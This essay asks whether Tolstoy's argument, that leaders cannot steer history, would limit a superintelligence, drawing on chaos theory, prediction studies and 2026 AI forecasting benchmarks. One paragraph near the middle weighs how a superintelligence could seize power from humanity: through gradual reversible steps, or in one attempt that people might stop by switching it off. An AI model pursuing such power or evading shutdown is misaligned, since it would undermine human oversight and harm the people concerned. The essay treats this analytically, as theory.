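# Whether Tolstoy's argument against individual agency applies to a superintelligence

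## Tolstoy's argument and the question it raises about superintelligence

Leo Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, first published in full in 1869, is a Russian novel about five aristocratic families during the Napoleonic Wars, particularly the French invasion of Russia in 1812. Its later parts contain long essays on history, and the second half of the epilogue (the Second Epilogue) consists entirely of them. In these essays, Tolstoy argues that no individual directs great events, however firmly emperors and generals believe that they do. He was thinking of human leaders. A superintelligence, a hypothetical artificial mind far more capable than any human, would lack some of the weaknesses that Tolstoy found in Napoleon but share others, so how much of the argument would apply to it is an open question.

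In the essays, Tolstoy criticizes several historians by name for how they explained Napoleon's power. Adolphe Thiers, a supporter of the Bonapartes, attributed it to virtue and genius, while the republican Pierre Lanfrey attributed it to trickery. Georg Gervinus and Friedrich Schlosser, who wrote general histories, looked for wider causes but did so inconsistently, treating Napoleon as a product of the Revolution in one place and the campaign of 1812 as a product of his misdirected will in another. Tolstoy parodies the whole genre in a short mock history of the period, in which Napoleon "killed many people because he was a great genius". He objects that historians had given up the old belief that God moves nations through chosen rulers, but had replaced those rulers with heroes of "extraordinary, superhuman capacities" without ever showing how one man's capacities could set six hundred thousand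 others marching.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Tolstoy does not lay the argument out in order. Its parts lie in Book Nine, which some editions count as volume 3, part 1, and in the Second Epilogue. Put together, they come to this:

1. A great event has countless small causes, and no leader can know them all. In the first chapter of *Book Nine* Tolstoy goes through the reasons people gave for the war of 1812, such as the wrongs done to the Duke of Oldenburg and the clumsy wording of a diplomatic note, and adds the readiness of each French corporal to serve a second term. Each is far too slight to have produced the war, yet the war needed them all. The point about knowledge comes in chapter 6 of the Second Epilogue, where Tolstoy writes that millions of obstacles may arise even in the simplest undertaking.

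2. People carry out an order only if circumstances already allow it. In chapter 5 of the Second Epilogue Tolstoy observes that the commands of historical figures mostly produce no effect, and sometimes the opposite of what they ordered. He gives the reason in chapter 6: a command succeeds when it happens to fit the course of events, and historians then forget the many others that went unexecuted.

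3. The real power lies with the millions who must consent to act. In *Book Nine*, chapter 1, the soldiers who fired the guns and moved the provisions had to agree to carry out the will of two "weak individuals", Napoleon and Tsar Alexander. In chapter 4 of the Second Epilogue Tolstoy gets to a similar place by elimination: a ruler's power over millions cannot be bodily strength, and it cannot be moral strength, which Louis XI and Metternich lacked, so it must lie in the ruler's relation to the people (a relation that he pictures in chapter 6 as a cone, with the commander at the tip).

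Therefore leaders do not steer events.

"Consent" here means any willingness to act as ordered, whether from belief, habit, pay or fear, so a conscript who marches only because the army shoots deserters has still consented.

Taken alone, the second premise is close to a truism. Nobody, however able, can do what circumstances rule out, and a leader who knew which orders circumstances allowed could give those. The third premise, that a leader depends on other people's consent, defeats a plan only if the planner cannot foresee or arrange that consent. A railway timetable depends on thousands of people turning up for work, and the trains mostly run. Tolstoy's answer in both cases is that leaders lack the knowledge they would need. "To know what can and what cannot be executed is impossible", he writes, and the soldiers' consent itself had, according to *Book Nine*, "an infinite number of diverse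 and complex causes". The argument therefore depends mostly on the first premise.

Not quite all of it, though. A forecaster who predicted a hurricane perfectly would still have no means of turning it, and a ruler who knew exactly why the people refused an order might have no other order that they would accept. Knowledge is necessary for steering, and some means of acting on the knowledge is necessary as well. (Tolstoy also makes a separate, fatalist claim in Book Nine, that "a king is history's slave", which does not depend on what the king knows.)

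The novel's scenes of war and command support Tolstoy's argument less than they seem to. In *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (1953), a study of Tolstoy's view of history, Isaiah Berlin reports that contemporaries, including a veteran of 1812, complained of factual errors, and that later scholars found that Tolstoy deliberately altered details to suit his thesis. The clearest case is the Russian commander Kutuzov. The early drafts followed authentic sources and showed him as a sly and corrupt courtier, but Tolstoy later made him a wise man who follows instinct and ignores the experts. Since Tolstoy chose the cases and reshaped some of them, they are not independent evidence, and the argument depends on its premises.

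### Explaining events and steering them

Tolstoy conflates the conclusion that leaders do not explain events with the conclusion that nobody can steer them. Steering here means reliably bringing about a chosen large-scale outcome, not merely being one of its causes. Both conclusions appear in chapter 7 of the Second Epilogue. Tolstoy asks what force moves nations and answers that it is the activity of all the people who take part. This is a claim about explanation, and he takes it so far as to conclude that the idea of a cause is "inapplicable" to history. He also concludes that leaders and their orders depend on events, whereas historians had supposed the reverse. This is a claim about what leaders can do, and he gives no separate argument for it.

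In the same chapter, Tolstoy compares leaders to the wave that a ship pushes ahead of it. People on board who see only the wave may think it leads the ship, when in fact the ship makes the wave. The comparison suits a politician who announces whatever is about to happen anyway. But a ship also has a helmsman, and his case shows that a person can steer an event while being a very small part of the explanation for it. He contributes almost nothing to the force that moves the ship, and a full account of why it is crossing the sea would be about wind, cargo and owners and might leave him out. Yet a few degrees on the wheel make the difference between reaching the harbour and hitting the rocks.

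A person can also cause an event without steering it. In Book Nine, Tolstoy mentions an undermined hill that collapses when the last navvy, a labourer on earthworks, strikes it with a mattock. The blow set off the collapse, but if the navvy did not know that the hill was ready to fall, they did not steer the outcome. Someone who had surveyed the hill could have brought it down with the same blow when they chose.

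In *Book Nine*, Tolstoy writes that there would have been no war if Napoleon had not taken offence at the demand to withdraw beyond the Vistula. He means this to diminish Napoleon's importance, because the war also depended on a great many other conditions. But he still grants that Napoleon's choice made a difference, which is more than his conclusion suggests. *Tolstoy's Mathematics in "War and Peace"* (2001) attributes to the novel the idea that single individuals "cannot influence in any sense the course of history", but judged by this passage, that is too strong.

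The historian Nikolai Kareev took a middle view in an 1887 critique, whose objections Berlin calls the most sensible anyone has raised against Tolstoy's theory. Kareev held that Napoleon was no demigod, but that events would have gone differently without him, and that some people's wills are more effective than others'. Kareev seems plainly right that individuals influence events. Steering events toward the outcome one wants is a stricter standard, and one can accept everything Kareev wrote and still doubt that Napoleon met it. In 1812 Napoleon changed the history of Europe but got almost nothing he wanted. He took Moscow, had to leave it, and lost the throne within two years.

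Whether historians can explain such events is a separate dispute. A 2022 blog post on Berlin's essay, *Tolstoy’s philosophy of history*, argues that they can, because research can identify, without grand laws of history, the mechanisms and conditions that made a particular event likely in its setting. That may well be correct, but it doesn't show that anyone can steer events. Historians explain an event after they know the outcome, whereas anyone who wants to steer has to choose the right act beforehand.

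Only the conclusion about steering bears on what a superintelligence could do. People who fear or look forward to a superintelligence care about what it could bring about much more than how later historians would divide the credit. If one agent had chosen a catastrophe in advance and reliably arranged for it to happen, it would be little comfort to learn that the catastrophe had a million causes.

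The last condition includes "in advance" and "reliably" to exclude coincidence, which Tolstoy illustrates with men hauling a log. Each man has an opinion about where it should go. When the log ends up where one of them said it should, it looks afterwards as though he gave the order. If enough people express wishes, some wish will match whatever happens. To show that someone steered events, one would have to write down the person's aims beforehand, count how many came about, and compare that with how many would have come about anyway. If Tolstoy is right that most orders come to nothing, Napoleon would do badly on this test.

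### The exception for a Deity

Tolstoy exempts only one agent from the argument, a Deity. At the start of chapter 6 of the Second Epilogue, he writes that only the will of a Deity, "not dependent on time", can relate to a whole series of events across years or centuries, and that only a Deity, "independent of everything", could determine the direction of humanity by will alone. He also writes in chapter 5 that nothing causes such a will and that no event controls it.

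Tolstoy uses the Deity as a standard of comparison, to describe what an agent would have to be like for its commands to produce events by themselves. He is not claiming that God runs history, and in chapter 4 he writes that historians cannot return to that belief because it "has been destroyed". Historians who credit Napoleon's words with moving millions of men treat Napoleon as that kind of agent, and Tolstoy points out that their account, taken literally, would require a miracle.

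A man falls short of the standard in two ways. First, he acts in time, so he cannot will a whole campaign at once. In Tolstoy's account, Napoleon never commanded an invasion of Russia. He ordered certain papers sent to Vienna, Berlin and Petersburg one day, and certain decrees sent to the army and the fleet the next. Each order concerned a single moment and was possible only because of an earlier one. Second, a man is one participant among many in what occurs, so his commands take effect only through his connection with the people who execute them.

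How far a superintelligence would resemble the man or the Deity depends on how the word is defined. Here it means a hypothetical artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking but still obeys physical law. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider the strongest version, which may have arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or any amount of computing power and memory, within the physics of this universe. They note that other definitions are weaker, and that whatever limits the strongest version also limits anything less intelligent.

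If one of Tolstoy's premises holds even for a mind of unlimited intelligence, it holds for every lesser mind too, but if it fails for the unlimited mind, it might still hold for a more modest one. This matters because the term "superintelligence" covers a wide range of minds. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), in a report from Google DeepMind, place machine intelligence on a continuum from human-level systems through superintelligence to a theoretical endpoint they call Universal AI. Tolstoy's argument could apply to a mind just past the human range but not to one near the endpoint.

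A superintelligence would almost certainly be subject to the condition of time. It would run on physical hardware, one step after another, and would learn the result of an action only after acting. It might issue more instructions in a minute than Napoleon issued in his reign, so its orders could follow events much more closely than his did, but they would still form a series. Nor would it be "independent of everything", since it would need chips and electricity, and its aims would have come from somewhere, presumably its training.

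The condition of taking part is harder to judge because it has a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, any agent inside the world takes part in what happens there, including a superintelligence. Tolstoy develops the narrow sense, in which a commander gives orders, other people do the work, and the commander therefore depends on them. He found this arrangement in armies, agriculture, trade and administration, and had no reason to consider orders carried out by anything other than people. A superintelligence that worked through people would be in Napoleon's position, but one that worked through machines or copies of itself might not be, or might be only to a lesser degree.

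Tolstoy exempts the Deity from his argument because it stands outside time and depends on nothing. He does not mention how much it knows, even though his argument against human leaders rests mostly on their ignorance. He also never discusses an agent between Napoleon and the Deity, one that acts in time and takes part in events but knows vastly more than any man. Berlin gives some reason to think that such an agent could shape events more than Napoleon did, because he reads the ignorance as a limit of human faculties rather than a feature of history itself. Heninger and Johnson give a reason for caution, since they argue that some important things would remain unpredictable even to an unlimited intelligence.

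In the First Epilogue, Tolstoy writes that historians who assume that great men lead humanity cannot explain the facts without bringing in "chance" and "genius". He could fairly reply that "superintelligence" likewise names extraordinary capacities without explaining how they move anybody. One difference is that historians credited Napoleon with genius because of his victories, whereas one can test an artificial mind's abilities before it has had any effect on the world. It is still reasonable to ask anyone who expects a superintelligence to steer events to name the means, whether that is persuasion, a workforce of copies, control of machines or something else, because high intelligence alone does not supply one.

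As of December 2026, there is no publicly known superintelligence. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think one may arrive as soon as 2027. On 30 November, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how intelligent a superintelligence becomes, with safeguards before each increase.

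The available evidence is limited to present AI systems, and their successes are much more informative about a superintelligence than their failures. If a present system can already do something that Tolstoy thought beyond any leader, a more capable one presumably could too. A failure counts against a superintelligence only if it comes from something that no amount of intelligence would remove, such as a physical limit on what anyone can predict, since greater ability might overcome other failures.

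## Ignorance of small causes

How much of Tolstoy's first premise applies to a superintelligence depends on whether he meant ignorance of facts that people could have gathered or of events that they couldn't have predicted. In 1812, nobody knew how many French corporals were willing to serve a second term, but a clerk could have found out by asking them. Asking would not have helped anyone learn what the weather in Smolensk would be on a particular day four months later. Greater intelligence helps much more with finding out about the corporals than with predicting the weather.

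Berlin thinks that, for Tolstoy, people cannot know the causes of events because the causes are too many and too small for anyone to see, remember, record and combine enough of them, not because they are hidden in principle. Berlin even writes that omniscience is possible in principle for "empirical beings", though nobody attains it in practice. Some of Tolstoy's own examples fit this reading well. In the pages on Borodino, the battle outside Moscow, he argues that Napoleon knew as little about the fighting as the lowliest of his soldiers. Cameras and radios reduce that kind of ignorance. Tolstoy also guessed that written histories contain perhaps 0.001 per cent of the elements that make up the real history of peoples, and a percentage suggests a quantity that someone could increase.

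The text does not fully settle the matter. Berlin also reports that Tolstoy insisted much of history is unchartable, and *Tolstoy's Mathematics in "War and Peace"* describes the future in the novel as fixed but "possibly in principle unknowable by humans". Both compare his view with that of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intellect that could calculate the whole future because it knew every force and the position of every particle. No superintelligence would match that intellect. But if Berlin is right, the premise describes a limit of human minds, and a mind with a far better memory and far more senses would be less limited.

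### Adding up individual tendencies

Tolstoy suggests a way to overcome this ignorance. Calculus deals with continuous motion by dividing it into infinitely small pieces and summing them. In volume 3 of the novel, he complains that historians instead pick an arbitrary large piece, such as the actions of one king, and treat it as the sum. He thinks they should start from the individual tendencies of people, which he calls "the differential of history", and learn to integrate them.

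Calculus has rules for combining its small pieces, but Tolstoy never gave such a rule for people. His one worked calculation concerns the fighting spirit of armies. If ten battalions destroy fifteen and lose four of their own, he writes 4*x* = 15*y* and concludes that the winners had almost four times the spirit of the losers. *Tolstoy's Mathematics in "War and Peace"* tests the rule on an army of a million that defeats ten men and loses one. The equation then gives the million men ten times the spirit of the ten, because it ignores the size of the winning army.

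Whether a superintelligence could do better depends first on whether people act independently. If a million voters each decided by tossing a coin, nobody could predict any one vote, but the total would fall within a tenth of a percentage point of half about 95% of the time, because the chance differences mostly cancel out. Insurers rely on the same effect when they set premiums without knowing whose house will burn down. In such cases we can predict the total without knowing the small causes, so Tolstoy asks for far more knowledge than the task needs. Berlin reports a similar objection from Kareev, who argued that we can ask what moved a group of people without first analysing every member's psychology, and that we regularly do so with profit.

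The accidents stop cancelling out once people copy each other. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs on a website and download the ones they liked. Some participants chose without seeing what others had done. The rest were split among eight separate "worlds" and could see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. All the worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but different songs became hits in each. The best songs rarely failed and the worst rarely succeeded, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

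Predicting the hits would therefore have required knowing when each person would arrive and what they would notice, as well as their taste. A war depends on imitation much more than a song's success does, because soldiers run when they see others running. Tolstoy's sum would have to include people's effects on one another, which makes it far harder than adding up a million coins.

### What intelligence can and cannot remove

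Such a sum faces five obstacles: uncollected data, a need for too much computation, people who change their behaviour in response to predictions, opponents who conceal or randomise their plans, and chaos.

A superintelligence could infer a great deal from limited data, but it could not recover a fact that left no trace. If nobody asked the corporals what they had decided and none of them wrote home about it, a superintelligence would have to estimate their decisions. It would know what to ask next time, and it could greatly reduce the problem by arranging surveys or sensors beforehand, although that takes time and access as well as thought. Some uncertainty would remain even then, because a corporal who has not made up his mind has no decision to report.

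Intelligence helps most with the problem of computation. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala summarises the sceptics' argument that possibilities multiply in an unpredictable environment, so a mind needs exponentially more resources to evaluate them. Three hundred people who each face one yes-or-no choice can produce more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. But good forecasters find a theory that lets them skip most of the combinations, and one would expect a superintelligence to be good at finding better theories. Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, but replies that this gives no reason to think humans are near them.

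People are harder to predict when they react to the prediction. A forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that ruins it, and a forecast of a traffic jam may clear the road. The forecaster can keep the forecast secret, though acting on it may reveal it. The economist Herbert Simon showed in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* (1954) that even a public forecast can sometimes be right. Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will get *x* per cent of the vote, and voters' reactions turn the result into *f*(*x*). If a small change in the announcement makes only a small change in the result, there must be at least one number for which *f*(*x*) = *x*. A pollster who understood the voters well enough could find that number and announce it. Intelligence is therefore a great help when reactions change gradually with the announcement, but it cannot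 produce a true forecast for someone who will hear it and do the opposite.

Opponents can defeat prediction on purpose. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who tosses a fair coin each time will win half the games on average against anyone, however intelligent. Hiding a plan is weaker protection, because a clever enemy can often work it out from purchases, movements and silences. But randomising only hides which of the available options a player will choose. A beginner who chose chess moves by rolling dice would be very hard to predict and would still lose to any competent player. Tolstoy's premise makes no allowance for cases like this, where the outcome is almost certain although the moves are not.

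### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Heninger and Johnson argue that a superintelligence would not be omniscient because some systems are chaotic. A system is chaotic if small errors in our knowledge of it grow exponentially with time. Weather is the standard example. Simulations of the atmosphere predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on historical records for that place and time of year.

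Laplace's intellect escapes this problem because it knows the starting point exactly. Any physical mind has to start from measurements, and measurements have errors. Suppose that the error in some forecast doubles every three days. If the error is *e* at the start and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches *E*, the forecast lasts for

3 × log₂(*E*/*e*) days.

Making the measurements a thousand times better, or about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), extends the forecast by about 30 days. A millionfold improvement adds about 60 days, and a billionfold improvement adds about 90. Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 4 × 10³⁶ times better. A superintelligence with vastly better instruments than ours might therefore see only a few months further ahead.

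The improvement also has a limit. Heninger and Johnson point out that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can amplify to a visible scale surprisingly quickly. More thought does not help, because the missing information does not exist. This gives Tolstoy a better argument than the one Berlin attributes to him, because for chaotic systems, at least, ignorance of small causes is a feature of the world and would limit any mind inside it.

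It is hard to say how much of history is like this. Heninger and Johnson write that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. They say it is at least partly unsolved whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainty into different decisions, but they think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. Even if it does, errors in predictions about societies need not double every three days, or at any constant rate. Some facts about societies barely change, so it is possible to make a reasonable estimate of next year's population of France, for example, without knowing about anyone's neurons.

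Averages also often remain predictable in chaotic systems. Forecasters can't predict the temperature in Moscow on a given day next January, but they can predict that it will be colder than in July. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of fairly simple chaotic systems can be predicted reliably, and that a superintelligence might do this better than people do. They add that in more complicated systems the statistics can shift unpredictably, or differ altogether depending on how the system started. A long peace, with its steady rates of births and bankruptcies, may resemble the simple systems, while a revolution looks more like the complicated ones because it changes those rates. Tolstoy's premise is probably strongest for years like 1812, which he chose to write about.

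### How well people can predict people

*Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had data on 4,242 families from a study that had followed the children since birth, with 12,942 variables covering the years up to age nine. They also saw the true outcomes for half of the families and could use any method they liked.

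The predictions were poor. The organisers scored each team on families whose outcomes it had not seen. A score of 1 meant perfect prediction, and 0 meant no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best scores were about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables picked by a researcher did almost as well as the best entries.

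This gives Tolstoy limited support. The teams had thousands of variables but only about two thousand families to learn from, so part of the failure came from having too few examples, and a mind that already understood family life very well would need fewer. Other causes were not in the data. A parent might fall ill when the child was twelve, and no analysis of a survey from age nine would reveal it. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* and concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large datasets and complex algorithms. Neither study measures how predictable a whole population is, which matters more for steering a nation than how predictable one child's grades are.

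Work on social cascades is closer to Tolstoy's subject, because it concerns how one person's act spreads to thousands of others. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely posts on Twitter would spread. They had unusually extensive data on the users, the content and the users' past success, yet their best models explained less than half of the variation in cascade size. In a simulation of a similar network, they could make very good predictions, but only with perfect knowledge and when all posts were equally appealing. A little uncertainty about each post's appeal made even the best possible predictions substantially less accurate. A superintelligence would presumably judge a post's appeal better than those models did, though it's hard to see how it could do so perfectly.

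### AI systems and expert forecasters

These studies tested methods that are now old, and AI systems have since become much better at forecasting. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, were still modestly ahead of AI systems. The evidence came from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares the accuracy of AI systems and superforecasters on questions about future events.

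The superforecasters' lead had gone by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41 per cent of the time. The figure was around 15 per cent for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A program generates half of the test's questions from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and AI systems have an advantage on these because they can look up large amounts of data. The other questions come from prediction platforms and often concern novel events. Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions.

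*Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasts, objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems with human scores from 2024, which are now two years old. The objection is reasonable, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. But the objection does not apply to the tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions each season.

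The professionals were well ahead in those tournaments until recently. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's score for each season, where zero is a tie. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. In the second quarter of 2025 the score was −20.03, meaning that the AI team typically gave the true outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. It was −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer difference is about a quarter of one per cent, far too small to be significant. The best individual humans still have an edge, since four of the ten professionals finished above every AI system, but professionals took only six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

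AI systems have also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI system was leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. Alexander (2026) wrote in November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones.

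These results count against Tolstoy, who thought that anyone who claimed to foresee events was an impostor. In the novel, the military theorists at the council of Drissa all talk equal nonsense. But the best forecasters of 2026, human and artificial, are reliably better than ordinary ones at predicting political and economic events some months ahead, even though none of them has anything close to a full list of the small causes.

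It is much less clear how much better a forecaster could become. The market questions on ForecastBench come with the current price on a prediction market, which is itself a forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of 11 August and found that 442 did worse than the price they had received. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had clearly beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Perhaps the price is already near the limit of what anyone can know, or perhaps people and AI systems fail to improve on it because they all read the same news. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for a superintelligence.

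There is some evidence that AI systems can beat market prices. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting the founder of a start-up whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events. Alexander believes the story but allows that luck could explain such results. Founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it, so it is hard to know how typical this case is. If many traders used such a system, prices would also move towards its forecasts and the profits would shrink, which is again the problem of people reacting to predictions.

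Forecasting tournaments also test only part of what steering requires, so a system could win every tournament on Metaculus and still give poor advice on what to do. Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but an agent that wants to steer has to know what would happen under each action it could take. Alexander lists conditional forecasts like these first among the abilities that remain to be tested, and gives the example of how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Such forecasts are hard to score because only one of the futures being compared happens. They are also easy to get wrong by mistaking a correlation for a cause, an error that need not spoil an ordinary forecast. For example, seeing people carry umbrellas is a good reason to predict rain, but handing out umbrellas will not cause it.

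### Correction in place of prediction

One possible reply to the whole argument from ignorance is that steering requires forecasts only as far ahead as the next correction. Someone balancing a broom upright on one palm cannot predict which way it will lean a minute from now, but by watching it and moving their hand when it tips, they can keep it up for as long as they have the patience.

An agent in a chaotic system can limit the growth of errors by observing the results of its actions and correcting course often. If errors double every three days, they grow by only about 26 per cent between daily corrections, compared with a thousandfold between monthly ones. Sensitivity to small causes can even help the agent, because a small push in the right place has a large effect. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that tiny, repeated adjustments can hold a chaotic system on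 a regular path.

Social events seem to allow this too. Martin and colleagues had trouble predicting the size of a cascade before it began, but Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades Be Predicted?*, waited until people had begun to share a photograph on Facebook. After the first five shares they could predict whether it would reach twice that number with nearly 80 per cent accuracy, where guessing would be right half the time, and their predictions of further growth improved as they watched more of each cascade. An agent that wanted a message to spread could release twenty versions and put its effort behind whichever one was growing. It would not have to know beforehand which would succeed. (It would have to react quickly enough and with enough force, which is a matter of how far its orders reach.)

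Feedback also teaches an agent to do better next time, but some subjects provide much less of it than others. Sotala cites a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions by whether experience makes people good at them. Weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters perform well, while parole officers, intelligence analysts and stock brokers perform badly. A weather forecaster faces the same task every day and soon learns whether yesterday's forecast was right, but an intelligence analyst may never find out. Many of the professions in the second group involve predicting what people will do, which was Tolstoy's subject. A superintelligence could partly make up for the lack of feedback by studying the records of a million parole decisions, where one officer sees a few hundred, but it could not do the same for events that have happened only once.

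Correction fails when the result comes too late to act on, or when the act can't be undone. Napoleon entered Moscow in mid-September 1812 and waited for Alexander to ask for peace. After five weeks no offer had come, and it was clear that waiting had failed. By then the army could no longer get out of Russia before winter, and the best alternatives were gone. A nuclear launch is a more extreme case, because whoever orders it learns whether it was a mistake only after it can't be undone.

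Being able to retry failed steps can greatly improve a plan's chance of success. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, and one failure ruins the plan. It succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If the planner can notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to about 97.5 per cent, even though the planner's foresight is no better. To match that without retries, it would need to be right about 99.75 per cent of the time at each step, making one-twentieth as many mistakes.

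An intelligent planner would therefore avoid plans that depend on unpredictable steps when it could. Engineers cannot calculate the path of every eddy in a river, so they build a dam, which works regardless of the eddies. A superintelligence that wanted to become rich or influential over ten years could proceed in small, reversible steps, and Tolstoy's small causes would be little more than a nuisance to it. They would be a much greater problem for one that tried to seize power from an alert humanity in a single attempt. It could rehearse parts of the plan and simulate others, but it could not practise the whole plan on the people concerned, and if the attempt failed, they might switch it off before it could try again.

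## How much an order can do

An agent that corrects its course as it goes still has to get each correction to whoever will carry it out. Tolstoy thought commanders had little power over this step too. In chapter 6 of the Second Epilogue, he argues that each order covers only a single moment, so historians who write that Napoleon ordered the invasion of Russia combine millions of small orders into one wish, just as they combine millions of small events into "the invasion".

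This alone does not prevent anyone from steering events. A long series of orders can serve a single purpose if whoever gives them keeps that purpose in mind, just as a novelist can follow a plan while writing one word at a time. Tolstoy must therefore also show that Napoleon's orders had no common purpose and only seem to have had one in retrospect.

### The orders that historians forget

Tolstoy's main example is the invasion of England. By his account, Napoleon gave orders for it throughout his reign and spent more time and effort on it than on anything else, yet never attempted it. Instead he invaded Russia, which he repeatedly said he wanted as an ally. Tolstoy explains that the orders about Russia happened to agree with the course of events and the orders about England did not. He compares this to stencilling, where the painter lays colour on from every side and the figure takes the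 shape of the hole in the stencil, whichever way the brush moves.

The comparison describes a real mistake. Suppose a ruler issues a thousand orders, a hundred in each of ten directions, and circumstances allow only one of the directions. Officials carry out a hundred orders, all consistent with each other, and never act on the other nine hundred. A historian who studies only what happened will see a ruler with one clear purpose. Outcomes also distort how people judge orders. In the chapters on Borodino, Tolstoy argues that Napoleon's plan was no worse than the plans behind his earlier victories, and that experts criticized it only because he did not win.

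England is an awkward example for Tolstoy, though, because Napoleon knew that the British navy was the obstacle. By August 1805 he could see that his own fleet would not clear the Channel, so he marched the army he had assembled on the coast against Austria instead, and won at Austerlitz that December. He did not get the invasion he wanted, but he was doing more than giving orders at random, since he recognized that one order was impossible and gave a different one.

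Tolstoy's claim would be easier to check for an AI system than for Napoleon, because software can log every instruction, including those nobody carried out.

### Capacity and selection

Chapter 6 and the battle scenes contain two complaints about orders that are easy to confuse. The first is that a leader can send only so many orders, and they may arrive too late. The second is that only the orders that circumstances already permit will take effect, however many the leader sends. Sending more orders faster solves only the first problem. To solve the second, a leader has to know what people can carry out, or change the circumstances so that they can carry out more.

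At Borodino, Napoleon stood more than a mile from the village that gave the battle its name and could see little except smoke. In one scene, Tolstoy has an adjutant gallop up with the news that the French have taken the bridge there, and ask whether the troops should cross. Napoleon orders them to form up on the far side and wait. But the Russians retook and burned the bridge almost as soon as the adjutant left. This is a failure of capacity caused by delay, and a radio would have solved most of the problem. Delay is separate from the number of orders a leader can send, since a rider carrying a thousand pages can still arrive late.

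Napoleon's written plan for the battle failed for other reasons. According to Tolstoy, the troops could not carry out any of its four orders.

| Order | Why it failed, in Tolstoy's account | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 102 guns shell the Russian earthworks from positions that Napoleon chose | The shells could not reach the earthworks | Knowing the range |
| Prince Poniatowski goes through the wood and gets round the Russian left | Russian troops under Tuchkov blocked the way | Knowing where Tuchkov was, or a stronger force |
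| General Campan goes through the wood and seizes the first earthwork | His division had to re-form under fire as it came out, and fell back | Knowing about the fire, or another route |
| The Viceroy takes Borodino village and goes on to attack the main redoubt | The Russians drove him back to the river | A stronger force |

A hundred extra couriers carrying the same four orders would have changed nothing. Some of the missing knowledge was available to Napoleon, since Marshal Ney had warned him that moving through the wood might disorder Campan's division. Knowledge would have helped the Viceroy less. Napoleon could have used it to choose another place to attack, but taking the redoubt from the Viceroy's side required more men. Napoleon kept the infantry of the Imperial Guard in reserve all day, so he had some power to change the circumstances and chose not to use it.

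The opposite case comes at the end of the same day, when an order is communicated successfully but still fails. Tolstoy has Kutuzov announce that the Russians will attack in the morning. The news spreads through the whole army with its wording changed but its meaning intact, because the soldiers hear what they already want to believe. But the army had lost too many men to attack, and it retreated.

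Extra capacity can partly make up for missing knowledge, because someone who can send many orders and see the results quickly can find out by trial which ones work, as long as the trials take few resources and do little harm. Campan's division, for example, learned that the way through the wood was bad by taking it.

### The arithmetic of control

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who studied how machines and animals keep themselves stable, stated the limit on capacity as the law of requisite variety. "Variety" is the number of different states that something can take. Suppose that nine different disturbances can strike a system, that its regulator has three possible responses, and that no response produces the same outcome against two different disturbances. Each response can then produce the desired outcome against one disturbance at most, so the regulator can achieve that outcome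 in at most three of the nine cases. Across all nine, at least three different outcomes will occur.

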